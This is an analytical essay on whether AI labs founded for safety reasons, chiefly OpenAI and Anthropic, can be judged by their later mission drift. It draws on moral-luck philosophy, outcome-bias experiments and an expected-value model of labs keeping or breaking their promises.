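# Mission drift at AI labs and the verdict on safety-motivated projects

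## Why labs were founded to make AI safer, and what they promised

OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable AI systems in the world, and both began as attempts to make that technology safer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in December 2015 as a non-profit. A group of senior people who had left OpenAI started Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. The founders of both set out to build AI at least as capable as people, though they thought it could do immense damage if its makers made mistakes. They asked donors, investors and researchers for help on the understanding that they would act differently from an ordinary technology company when it mattered.

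In a *safety-motivated push*, people try to develop a technology faster, or at the frontier, because they think this will lower the risk of catastrophe. The frontier means the most capable systems at a given time.

### The case for careful people at the frontier

The argument for founding these labs rests on the premise that powerful AI will be built even if careful groups decline to build it. If so, a careful group that stays out only leaves the lead to somebody else. On this view, if it works at the frontier instead, it can study the newest systems for dangers, set norms that other developers copy, and slow down when that matters most.

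Anthropic's argument for building large models rests mainly on safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons why small models are not enough. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety techniques work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models too. OpenAI put more emphasis on influence. Its 2018 Charter argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to address the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

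OpenAI's founders were using the argument months before they had a name for the organisation. *OpenAI email archives* collects their messages, which became public through a later court case between two of them, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. (Google owned DeepMind, the London laboratory that many people regarded as the leader in the field.) A month later Altman proposed a project in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". The founders also worried a great deal about who would control the technology. Musk feared that DeepMind would end up with one mind ruling the world, and both men expected many AIs in many hands to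 keep any single bad actor in check. The public announcement, *Introducing OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2015), was milder. It said that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did the world would need a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. The backers committed $1 billion.

Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei ran the new company. Anthropic (2021) announced $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and said it would focus on research for the time being, above all on making large AI systems more reliable and easier to interpret. It later summarized its argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its model to behave. There Anthropic calls itself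 "a calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The document does not name those developers, but Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build a safety-first company, so they presumably had OpenAI in mind as well as Google. Anthropic's founders therefore used the same reasoning as OpenAI's, partly in response to OpenAI itself.

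### One more competitor

Critics answered OpenAI within a week. In *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander (2015) imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Because testing takes time, Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good and make the race unfair. OpenAI planned to publish its work, which Alexander thought would hand every advance to the most careless person able to use it. He also allowed that the founders might have seen the competition already heating up and gambled on openness because it might let at least some safety research happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a more mixed view in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), where he wrote that openness looked mostly beneficial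 in the short run, with complicated effects after that.

Musk forwarded Alexander's essay to colleagues in January 2016. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the organisation got closer to building AI, and that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits. His reply was a fair answer on publishing, but it didn't address the race to build AI, which a secretive competitor can speed up as much as an open one.

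Ben Hoffman made that argument in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017). While DeepMind had a comfortable lead, it could stop and check its work if it thought it was about to do something dangerous. A credible rival removes that freedom, even if the rival is careful too. Each team trusts itself more than it trusts the other, so each has a reason to skip a few safety steps to finish first, and each can see that the other is reasoning the same way. Hoffman concluded that OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it had been before.

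Commenters on the essay thought this gave OpenAI too much credit. Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed, so the field had never had only two competitors. One commenter argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had done far more than OpenAI to spur competitors in Asia. Another thought it helped to have safety warnings come from people who also did first-rate AI research, since others in the field would listen to them. Both sides could agree that races are dangerous, but they disagreed about how much one more lab adds to a race already under way.

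Three terms help clarify that dispute. *Acceleration* means causing dangerous AI capabilities to arrive earlier. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had taken the action in question. The *sign* of an action is positive if, on balance, the action lowers catastrophic risk compared with the counterfactual, and negative if it raises it. If the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without a certain lab and is 8% with it, the lab's sign is positive, even if it also brought dangerous systems forward by a year. If the chance with the lab is 11%, the sign is negative, however sincere the founders were. The argument has gone on for more than ten years because nobody can observe the counterfactual.

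The terms also show a gap in the founders' premise that AI was coming anyway. Altman may well have been right that nobody could stop AI, but it might have come later without OpenAI.

### What the labs promised

Andy Matuschak observed in notes on Anthropic's *Core views* that it doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although the founders, funders and staff would all have strong incentives to accelerate. Matuschak wrote that any claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Good intentions are a poor justification, since every founder has them. A lab can offer outsiders some kind of promise, and labs have offered four kinds, some much harder to break than others.

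The first is legal form. OpenAI began as a non-profit with no shareholders, and Altman wanted its researchers to have a financial upside that did not depend on what they built. When OpenAI later took in investors, it capped their returns. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that unlimited profit might tempt it to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity."

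A published charter is easier to change, because the organisation that wrote it can usually rewrite it. OpenAI made its best-known promise in its Charter: if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Under the Charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. By April 2026, the company had a new statement of principles that did not mention stepping aside, as Anna Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles*.

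A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Core views*, Anthropic said it planned to make commitments that outsiders could check. It would develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if they met safety standards, and it would let an independent organisation evaluate both their capabilities and their safety. A safety framework can include a *pause commitment*, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Labs write these frameworks themselves and have since loosened some of them.

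The weakest kind of promise is the informal assurance, given by a founder in an email or a conversation. In November 2015 Altman told Musk in an email, which OpenAI has published, that the new organisation's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts would refer to this rule. The email bound nobody, so its value depended on what later went into the bylaws.

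Informal assurances can also contradict public ones. OpenAI's launch announcement encouraged its researchers to publish. Three weeks later, Sutskever told the other founders that it would eventually be fine not to share the science, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". A researcher who joined for the openness was therefore relying on a different promise from a founder who had read Sutskever's email. When a commenter told Hoffman that insiders already regarded the "open" as only a name, Hoffman replied that insiders' private hints count for little compared with institutional incentives.

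### The cost comes first

These promises are almost entirely about future conduct. OpenAI's promise to help a rival applies only when somebody is close to AGI. Anthropic expects its most important research to be on systems near human level. *Core views* also considers the case where AI safety proves practically unsolvable, in which Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could stop in time. A lab that fails at that point will have failed at much of its purpose, even if it has done everything else well.

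OpenAI faced competition for staff from the day it launched. That morning, 11 December 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and asked whether he could raise pay by $100,000 to $200,000 per person. The next day OpenAI gave each member of the founding team another $100,000 a year. By February Musk was saying that OpenAI needed a significant achievement within six to nine months so that the best researchers would take notice. Altman was passing on a rumour about DeepMind, and a bidding war for staff is not the same as dangerous capabilities arriving sooner, but this was the pressure that Hoffman would later describe.

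Some benefits came early. Hoffman readily granted that OpenAI employed people doing real safety work. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and other publicly available systems had narrowed. This restraint came at some commercial cost and counts in the company's favour, but it lasted only about a year and applied to a system Anthropic itself had built. The larger benefits were still to come, and they depended on the lab remaining an organisation that would deliver them.

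### Mission drift

*Mission drift* is a lasting shift in an organisation's conduct away from the purpose or promises that justified creating or supporting it. It is fairly common outside AI. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, declared that companies should serve their workers, customers and communities as well as their shareholders. A political backlash followed, and many companies walked back their environmental and social commitments. A saver who chose a fund manager for its climate pledges, and then saw the manager abandon them, has experienced mission drift as a supporter. Scholars of corporate law use a narrower term, *amoral drift*, for the process by which market pressure makes managers give up social aims. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, takes the term from the economists Oliver Hart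 and Luigi Zingales and applies it to OpenAI and Anthropic. Mission drift includes amoral drift but can also have other causes, such as rivalry between states or a sincere change of mind.

The definition is based on conduct because a lab's wording and its conduct can each change without the other. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) notes that the last rewrite dropped the word "safely", which is a bad sign but does not by itself show that anyone at the company behaved differently. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but the team got around 1–2%, according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation.

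A donor to OpenAI in 2015, or a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2021, could not know what would come later. They had the argument for the lab, the objection to that argument, and promises about how the lab would behave years later. In return, they accepted an immediate risk of speeding up AI development. The labs have since dropped some of those promises. What can we infer from a lab's later conduct about the earlier decision to found, fund or join it?

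## Can later events change the verdict on an earlier decision?

In 2018 OpenAI published a promise that would be missing from its principles eight years later. That sentence is true, but nobody could have written it in 2018. The philosopher Arthur Danto called such sentences *narrative sentences*, because they describe one event by referring to a later one. The best-known example from his *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) is "The Thirty Years War began in 1618." *What did Danto show?* (Northcott, 2026) retells the thought experiment behind it, in which an Ideal Chronicler records every event in full as it happens. In 1618 the Chronicler could have recorded every detail of the defenestration of Prague, the incident that set off the war, but not that a thirty-year war had begun. The later fighting made a new description of the incident true without changing what happened in Prague.

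Arguments about AI labs often use narrative sentences, which describe an earlier event in terms of a later one. Saying that a donor funded a lab that dropped its promises may be accurate, but it sounds like an accusation. On the day of the gift, no one could have said more than that the lab might or might not keep its promises. A fair judgement of the gift has to start from what could be known that day.

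Northcott thinks philosophers have made too much of Danto's examples, but usefully distinguishes two reasons a description can be unavailable. Sometimes the future is still open, as it was in Prague. At other times the facts are already there, but people lack the concept they need to see them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils, and neither noticed the scored rocks and moraines that glaciers had left all around them.

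Mission drift could resemble either case. If a lab's later conduct depended on events that had not yet happened, research in 2015 could not have revealed it. If it followed from pressures and loopholes already in plain view, somebody could have spotted them. OpenAI's founders had a better excuse in the first case than in the second, but they could not claim, as Darwin could, that they lacked the concept. Before the launch, Altman had proposed a board veto over dangerous releases, so it had occurred to them that the organisation might go wrong.

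### Four verdicts

An *outcome verdict* is a judgement of how an action turned out, based on everything we know now. A *decision verdict* is a judgement of whether a choice was reasonable, based only on what the person could have known at the time. People also judge the character of the person who chose, and the policy of making such choices. Many quarrels about AI labs come from treating these four verdicts as one.

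A lab's later conduct directly changes the verdict on the outcome of founding it. If the lab abandons the safeguards that were supposed to make it worth having, the effect of founding it gets worse, and we should say so whatever the founders intended.

The verdict on a decision rests on the evidence available when the person made it. That includes whatever they would have found by asking, so a donor who never looked at a lab's bylaws cannot plead ignorance of them. Later events can change the verdict only by correcting our view of what evidence was available at the time.

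Judging someone's character from later events is harder. A founder who breaks a promise under pressure may have been insincere from the start, or may have meant it and later changed. Later conduct is evidence for both explanations, and only a closer look at the record can distinguish them. The conduct also has to be the person's own. We can learn little about a donor's character from a lab's drift if the donor had no say in it, but we may learn a good deal from how the donor reacted on finding out.

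The policy verdict depends on how often such projects go wrong, so each new case bears on it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, compare this kind of learning to drawing cards. A draw teaches you about the deck only if you don't already know what is in it. The rate at which safety-motivated labs go wrong is unknown, and there are very few cases to learn from. Someone deciding whether to fund Anthropic in 2021 could look at more than five years of OpenAI's conduct, but no such record existed when OpenAI was founded in 2015. The same drift can therefore count against the next lab without counting against the choice to found the first one.

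### Gauguin's gamble

The decision verdict makes sense only if people can have adequate reasons for a choice before they know the result. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that they always can. In his essay "Moral Luck", first written for a symposium in 1976, he imagined a painter loosely based on Paul Gauguin who leaves his family to live and paint in Tahiti. The painter cares about what he is doing to them, but he cannot find out in advance whether he has the talent to make leaving worthwhile. Williams claimed that only success could justify the choice. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, interprets this to mean that success gives Gauguin a basis for thinking he was justified, which he lacks if he fails.

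Williams found no moral rule that could have justified Gauguin's choice beforehand. A rule that lets great artists leave their families doesn't help someone who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people convinced of their own greatness rewards self-delusion. If the conviction has to be reasonable, it is unclear how Gauguin could have established that, or whether he should have consulted professors of art. The founders of a safety-motivated lab have a similar problem, because a rule that lets careful people build dangerous technology is a poor one when everyone who wants to build it thinks they are careful.

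Gauguin could fail through what Williams called extrinsic or intrinsic luck, and the two count against his choice differently. If an injury on the voyage ends his painting, the luck is extrinsic. He has left his family for nothing, but he never learns whether he was wrong, so he lacks a justification without being *unjustified*. If he reaches Tahiti, paints for years and turns out to be mediocre, the luck is intrinsic. The project itself has failed, and the choice looks fundamentally wrong to him.

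An intrinsic failure need not lie in the person who made the choice. In Williams's other example, Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son for her lover Vronsky, and the relationship breaks down under the demands placed on it. That failure is intrinsic to her project, although it lies partly in him. If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended, but it would not have been a mistake in the same sense.

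### Is mission drift an internal failure?

At first glance, a lab that drifts is like a Gauguin who cannot paint. Resisting commercial pressure was a large part of what OpenAI and Anthropic offered their supporters, so a lab that gives in to its investors has failed at what it set out to do.

Whether drift is internal to a lab depends on what its founders told people they could withstand. Commercial pressure comes from outside, but founders who sought support by saying they would withstand it cannot treat it as a shipwreck. A government order to hand over the lab's models would be more like a shipwreck, unless the founders had also claimed that they could stand up to governments. A lab that drops a commitment because new evidence shows the commitment does no good may not have failed at all, even if it has moved away from what it promised.

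The verdict also depends on whose project we are judging. For a chief executive who rewrites the commitments, the failure is as personal as Gauguin's. For a donor, or a founder who left years earlier, the failure lies in other people, as Anna's lay partly in Vronsky. *Luck and Responsibility According to Bernard Williams* goes further than Williams and argues that internal luck does not exist. On this view, a project that fails because of something internal to it is never just unlucky. That is convincing for the chief executive but much less so for a donor who chose as carefully as anyone could and was then let down, though how far people answer for others' later choices is a separate question.

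Critics of the labs sometimes wrongly infer that the founders should have foreseen a failure because it was internal. In Williams's example, the failure comes from a lack of talent, which is about as internal as a cause can be, yet nobody could have detected it beforehand. Anyone who thinks that drift condemns the original decision also has to show that the drift was foreseeable.

Gauguin's example doesn't help defenders of the labs much either. Williams was mainly asking how Gauguin could look back on his own life, and he accepted that even a successful Gauguin might have no answer to his family's complaints. He also mentioned a trustee who puts children's money into a high-risk scheme. The trustee has no right to gamble with it, even if the children would get all the winnings, and success does not remove the objection. Founders of AI labs take risks on behalf of people who never agreed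 to them, so they seem more like the trustee than Gauguin. Their best answer relies on the premise that powerful AI is coming anyway, in which case staying out would not be a safe choice for those people.

### Luck and blame

Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the same symposium. In *Moral Luck*, a later version of that reply, he objects that Gauguin's deepest feelings about his choice need not be moral. If the judgement after the fact were moral, it would follow from a conditional judgement he could have made before he left: if I become a great painter, success will justify me, and if I don't, what I did will be unforgivable. The founders of a lab could have written down the same kind of conditional in 2015. Later events show which half applies but don't create a new standard.

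Nagel nevertheless thinks that luck pervades our moral judgements. He distinguishes four kinds, all with counterparts at an AI lab. *Constitutive luck* concerns the kind of person you are, including traits such as a founder's appetite for winning. *Circumstantial luck* concerns the tests you happen to face. If a lab has never received a lucrative offer to cut corners, its promises have been easy to keep, and its leaders may look better than they are. *Causal luck* concerns the earlier circumstances that shape a choice, and *resultant luck* concerns how the choice turns out.

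Resultant luck, or luck in how one's actions turn out, matters most for founders and donors. Nagel imagines a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and dies, the driver will blame himself for the death. If no child appears, he has been slightly careless and will hardly think about it. He is equally negligent in both cases and has no control over whether a child appears. Nagel suggests that in such cases we seem to multiply the fault by the seriousness of the result. A driver who was not at fault will feel terrible about the death but has nothing to reproach himself for, because there is no fault to multiply. By the same reasoning, a careless founder may deserve more blame if a lab turns out badly, but a careful founder deserves none even then.

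Political gambles fit the formula less well. The Decembrists, Russian officers who led their troops against the tsar in 1825, would have been heroes if they had won. They lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Here the result can apparently turn praise into blame even though nobody was careless. Nagel doesn't claim to have resolved this. He finds it irrational to judge people for things they can't control, but observes that we go back to doing it as soon as the argument is over.

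Philosophers whom Lang calls "anti-luckists" deny that luck can alter how much blame a person deserves. To explain why the verdicts on the two drivers feel so different, they can say that luck affects what we know about people. The drivers are equally blameworthy, but only one of them has had his brakes inspected. Baron and Hershey similarly note that after an accident it is usually hard to find out what somebody knew, and the severity of the damage is a clue to how negligent they were. On this view, a lab's drift cannot make its founders guilty of anything new, but it can give us a reason to re-examine what they knew and how careful they were at the time.

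This seems the better account of most cases, including the labs. Psychologists can test it, because if outcomes matter only as clues, they should stop mattering once we know everything the decider knew.

### What outcomes do to our judgement

Baron and Hershey tested whether a decision's outcome changes how people judge it. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read about medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician went ahead. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points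 higher after a success. Seven of the eight students who were asked whether outcomes ought to count said no, but those seven showed the effect too.

This is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result is not evidence of the decision's quality. The students may have suspected that physicians know things that a short description leaves out. To rule this out, another experiment used simple gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how a gamble would have turned out when someone refused it. Taking the safe $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. Similarly, a researcher who turned down a job at a lab will look wiser if the lab later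 drifts, even if the refusal was no better than a guess.

The last experiment tested whether outcomes also affect whom people trust. Participants imagined another student choosing between an ordinary deck of cards and a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. Each of them would get $20 if the card was red. The student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a loss than after a win, because a black card was a small reason to distrust the mystery deck. Yet after two wins, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

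Twenty students are a small sample, but the basic finding has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online. Each person read only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. These are large effects, at 1.10 and 0.77 standard deviations. The study used only one scenario. No group rated the decision without hearing the result, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from success raising the scores and how much from death lowering them.

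Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether outcomes should count. Only 44 people leaned towards no, and even they rated successful decisions higher. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, quite unlike the Pennsylvania students. Much of the public may not accept the idea of a decision verdict, which will matter to anyone who hopes to defend a lab's founders by appealing to what they knew at the time.

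The evidence is less settled for moral judgements than for judgements of quality. An earlier study by Gino, Shu and Bazerman found that chance results changed how ethical a decision seemed, but *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce this finding in its main test. People who call a founder foolish because of a bad result are probably showing a well-documented bias, but it is less clear that the same bias explains why they call a founder unethical.

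*Hindsight bias* is a different error, though it often occurs alongside outcome bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand. When he told some participants the outcome and asked what probability people who had not heard it would give, their answers were too high. Outcome bias can distort people's judgment of a decision even when the odds are fixed, as they were for the bypass patient. Someone who says that OpenAI was always bound to drift may be showing hindsight bias. Someone who agrees that the risk looked modest in 2015, but calls the founders reckless because it came true, is showing outcome bias. Documents from the time help correct hindsight bias, but they do little for outcome bias, which doesn't depend on misjudging the odds.

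### When a bad result is good evidence

Results are still evidence about whether an AI lab decided well. The participants in these experiments knew everything the decision-maker knew, and people who judge AI labs almost never do. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is proper evidence when the decision-maker had private information, and add that it is especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead us about that information. Founders who are raising money and hiring staff have such a motive.

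Suppose an outsider cannot tell whether the signs available to a lab's founders pointed to a 20% or an 80% chance of drift, and considers the two equally likely. If the signs were accurate and the lab then drifts, the outsider should become 80% confident that they pointed to 80%, because drift was four times as likely in that case. Thinking worse of the founders' decision as a result is not a bias. But if the founders' papers later show that every sign pointed to 20%, the drift is no longer a reason to think worse of their decision.

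A lab's risk of drifting can be high without being visible, since the reasons may have been ones that nobody outside a few rivals' boardrooms could have discovered. How a lab drifted is often better evidence of whether the founders could have foreseen it than the fact that it drifted. If the board rewrote the mission using a power that the original bylaws gave it, anyone who had read the bylaws could have seen that this was possible. If the change followed an upheaval that no one was predicting, the founders have a better defence.

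OpenAI's later retreat from openness bears differently on the decisions of different people. Sutskever emailed the other founders about such a move roughly three weeks after the launch, so they could foresee it. A researcher who joined after reading only the public announcement had no such warning. The retreat is evidence about what the founders were planning, but it doesn't show that the researcher was careless.

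### Two founders

Suppose Maya and Jonas each start a lab in the same year. They have the same advisers, bylaws and evidence, and each reasonably puts the chance of drift at 25%. As in the earlier illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 10% without a new lab, 8% with a lab that keeps its promises and 11% with one that drifts. For simplicity, these figures apply to each lab separately. Each founder therefore expects an 8.75% chance of catastrophe with the new lab (three quarters of 8% plus one quarter of 11%), which is lower than the 10% without it. Five years later both founders fall ill and retire, and outside boards appoint their successors. Maya's successor keeps her lab's promises, but Jonas's successor drops his lab's.

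The outcome verdicts are now opposite, because Maya's lab has lowered the risk by two percentage points and Jonas's has raised it by one. The two founders' decisions get the same verdict. Their characters do too, because nothing that happened after they retired was their own conduct. Jonas may well feel worse than Maya, and worse than a stranger who reads the news. Williams called this *agent-regret* and thought something would be wrong with a person who never felt it. Jonas can feel it, and try to repair some of the damage, without having chosen badly.

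The policy verdict changes slightly. If the original 25% came from two drifting organisations out of eight, the record is now three out of ten, so the next founder should estimate the chance of drift at 30%. That raises the expected chance of catastrophe to 8.9%. Founding a lab still looks worthwhile, but by a smaller margin.

Now suppose that the drift at Jonas's lab leads to an investigation, and the investigators find a memo in his files that he had never opened. The memo was written before the founding and shows that boards with those bylaws had abandoned their missions 80% of the time. With that chance of drift, the expected chance of catastrophe was 10.4%, and he should not have gone ahead. This time, the decision verdict on Jonas rightly changes.

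But Maya had the same evidence, including the same unread memo in her files, so her decision was just as bad as his. The only reason to doubt this is what happened at another lab. In practice she would probably escape scrutiny because, as Baron and Hershey observe, we do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well.

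## A model of a project whose value depends on kept promises

The risk figures for Maya's and Jonas's labs combine the harm a lab does by speeding up AI development with the good or harm that depends on whether it keeps its promises. We need to separate the two to work out when drift turns a good project into a harmful one.

### The formula

Let A be the harm from acceleration, which the lab causes whether or not it keeps its promises and can't undo. Let B be the benefit if the lab keeps its promises, and D the extra harm if it breaks them, for example by releasing a system it had promised to hold back. All three are changes in the chance of catastrophe, measured against the counterfactual. Let q be the probability that the lab keeps its promises, which has to be estimated separately.

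The lab produces B with probability q, causes D with probability 1 − q, and causes A either way. Its expected value is

V = qB − (1 − q)D − A

This is the same as q(B + D) − (A + D), so V is positive only if

q > (A + D) / (B + D)

The last step assumes that B + D is positive, meaning that the lab does more good by keeping its promises than by breaking them.

If A = 2, B = 6 and D = 1, in tenths of a percentage point of catastrophe risk, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. A founder who thinks the lab's chance of keeping its promises is above 3/7 should expect the lab to lower the risk.

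The sociologist James Coleman gives a similar formula for trust in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*. He describes a London banker who paid out £200,000 for a Norwegian shipowner based on a phone call, and treats the decision as a bet. You should trust someone if the odds that they will prove trustworthy exceed your potential loss divided by your potential gain. For an AI lab, the potential gain is B − A and the potential loss is A + D, which gives the same threshold as before. Coleman adds that the chance that the other person will prove trustworthy is often the least well known of the three quantities.

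Gabbay and Leenders (2002), in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, added the up-front cost, which becomes a loss if the promise fails. They studied a company whose salespeople sold water filters door to door and recruited other salespeople. Recruiters told stories that raised people's estimates of what they would gain. If the gain seems large enough, joining can look rational even when the story is probably false. Similarly, a founder who persuades donors that an AI lab might save the world hardly needs to persuade them that it will keep its word, because raising B from 6 to 60 lowers the threshold from 0.43 to about 0.05.

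### A good decision with a harmful result

If q is 0.7, the expected value is 4.2 − 0.3 − 2 = +1.9. The actual value will be +4 if the lab keeps its promises and −3 if it breaks them. On these numbers, founding the lab is the right decision even though it has a 30% chance of doing harm.

The estimates may be wrong, and that is a better reason to want an extra margin than the chance of a loss. An investor might want a margin to make up for that chance, but this makes less sense here because the units are already probabilities. A 70% chance of lowering the risk by 0.4 percentage points, combined with a 30% chance of raising it by 0.3, is a reduction of 0.19 points.

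Many labs will do some good before they drift. If this one delivers half of B, then drifts and causes all of D, the result is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, and the world faces the same risk as if nobody had founded the lab. If it delivers more than half of B before drifting, it does some good overall.

A lab may need much more than half the time to deliver half the benefit, since the labs expect their most important work to come late. Suppose a lab keeps its promises for the first eight of ten years, but two thirds of B would have come in the last two. It has delivered only 2 when it drifts, so the result is −1. Even a lab that drifts late enough to break even does worse than the +4 it would have reached by keeping its promises.

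### When the sign doesn't depend on promises

If A is larger than B, a lab does harm even if it keeps every promise. With A = 7 in the example, the result is −1 if the lab keeps its promises and −8 if it doesn't. The threshold is then 8/7, which no probability can reach. Hoffman's argument against OpenAI is close to this case, since he thought even a careful rival would add to the danger.

A push can also do good whether or not the lab keeps its promises. This requires B to be larger than A and D to be strongly negative. D measures harm, so a negative D means that, acceleration aside, a lab that breaks its promises still does some good. It might keep publishing useful safety research, or take customers from a more reckless company. If D is −3, the lab produces +4 if it keeps its promises and +1 if it breaks them.

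If D is −1, the threshold falls to 0.2, but a lab that breaks its promises still does less good than the harm it causes through acceleration. People who defend a drifted lab by pointing to its useful work therefore have to show that this work outweighs A, the harm from acceleration.

News that a lab has dropped a commitment should make almost everybody think worse of its effects. But it can change whether someone thinks the lab does more good than harm only if they believe the answer depends on the promises. Someone who agrees with Hoffman already thought the lab was harmful, and someone who thinks it is much better than its rivals can still think it does good.

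### If someone else would have built it

All these numbers depend on what would have happened without the lab. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 9.6% if the lab exists and keeps its promises, and 10.3% if it exists and breaks them. The original example then assumes a 10% chance without the lab. The table keeps the lab's conduct fixed and changes only the chance without the lab. Effects are in tenths of a percentage point, and a plus sign means lower risk.

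| What happens without the lab | Risk without the lab | Effect if it keeps its promises | Effect if it breaks them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes its place for some time | 10.0% | +4 | −3 |
| A careless company builds the same systems at the same time | 10.4% | +8 | +1 |
| An equally careful company builds them and keeps the same promises | 9.6% | 0 | −7 |
| Its staff work elsewhere and win stricter rules for all labs | 9.5% | −1 | −8 |

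"Someone else would have built it" could describe either the second row or the third. In both, A is zero, because the dangerous systems arrive at the same time anyway. If the other company is careless, B rises to 8 and D falls to −1, so the lab does good even if it drifts. If the other company is just as careful, B is also zero, so the lab can't improve on what would have happened, and it makes things worse if it breaks its promises. A founder who uses the argument to escape blame for acceleration must also give up credit for anything the other company would have done, including safety work that any company would do to protect its brand. If the other company would have built the systems two years later, A is not zero.

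The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this comparison before he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he felt worse about the current AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic, and that he thought the company was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He noted that one also has to imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and that the comparison might be misleading because so many safety-minded people are concentrated there. His overall view is closest to the second row of the table, and his caveat points to the fourth.

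A world without the lab would also differ from today's in more than the lab's absence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes an earlier mathematical model of the kind of race Hoffman feared, in which firms cut safety in response to one another. If the model is right, some of the current haste at other companies may be a response to the lab, and that part belongs in A.

The last two columns differ by 7 in every row. This difference is B + D, the amount by which the lab lowers the risk by keeping its promises instead of breaking them. It doesn't depend on what would have happened without the lab, so people who disagree about whether Anthropic should exist can still agree on how much it matters that Anthropic keeps its word.

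### Nobody has measured these quantities

The numbers in the example are invented, and no better ones are available. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast to develop AI, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger. B is therefore a matter of judgement.

Even the sign of A is uncertain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which accumulates each month, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Moving faster means fewer months of exposure but leaves less time for research to make the next step safer. Suppose existing models add 0.2 units of risk every month until the transition to much more advanced AI is over. Finishing a year early avoids 2.4 units. If another year of safety research would have removed 4 units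 of danger from the remaining steps, A is 1.6. If it would have removed only 1 unit, A is −1.4 and acceleration helps.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that, other things equal, faster development makes researchers less likely to solve the main safety problems in time. Much of their work is forecasting what new systems will be able to do and testing whether they are dangerous, and this work loses value when developers race ahead. If so, acceleration is harmful in itself and also makes B smaller. I find this more convincing than the hope that speed will help, though it rests on argument rather than measurement.

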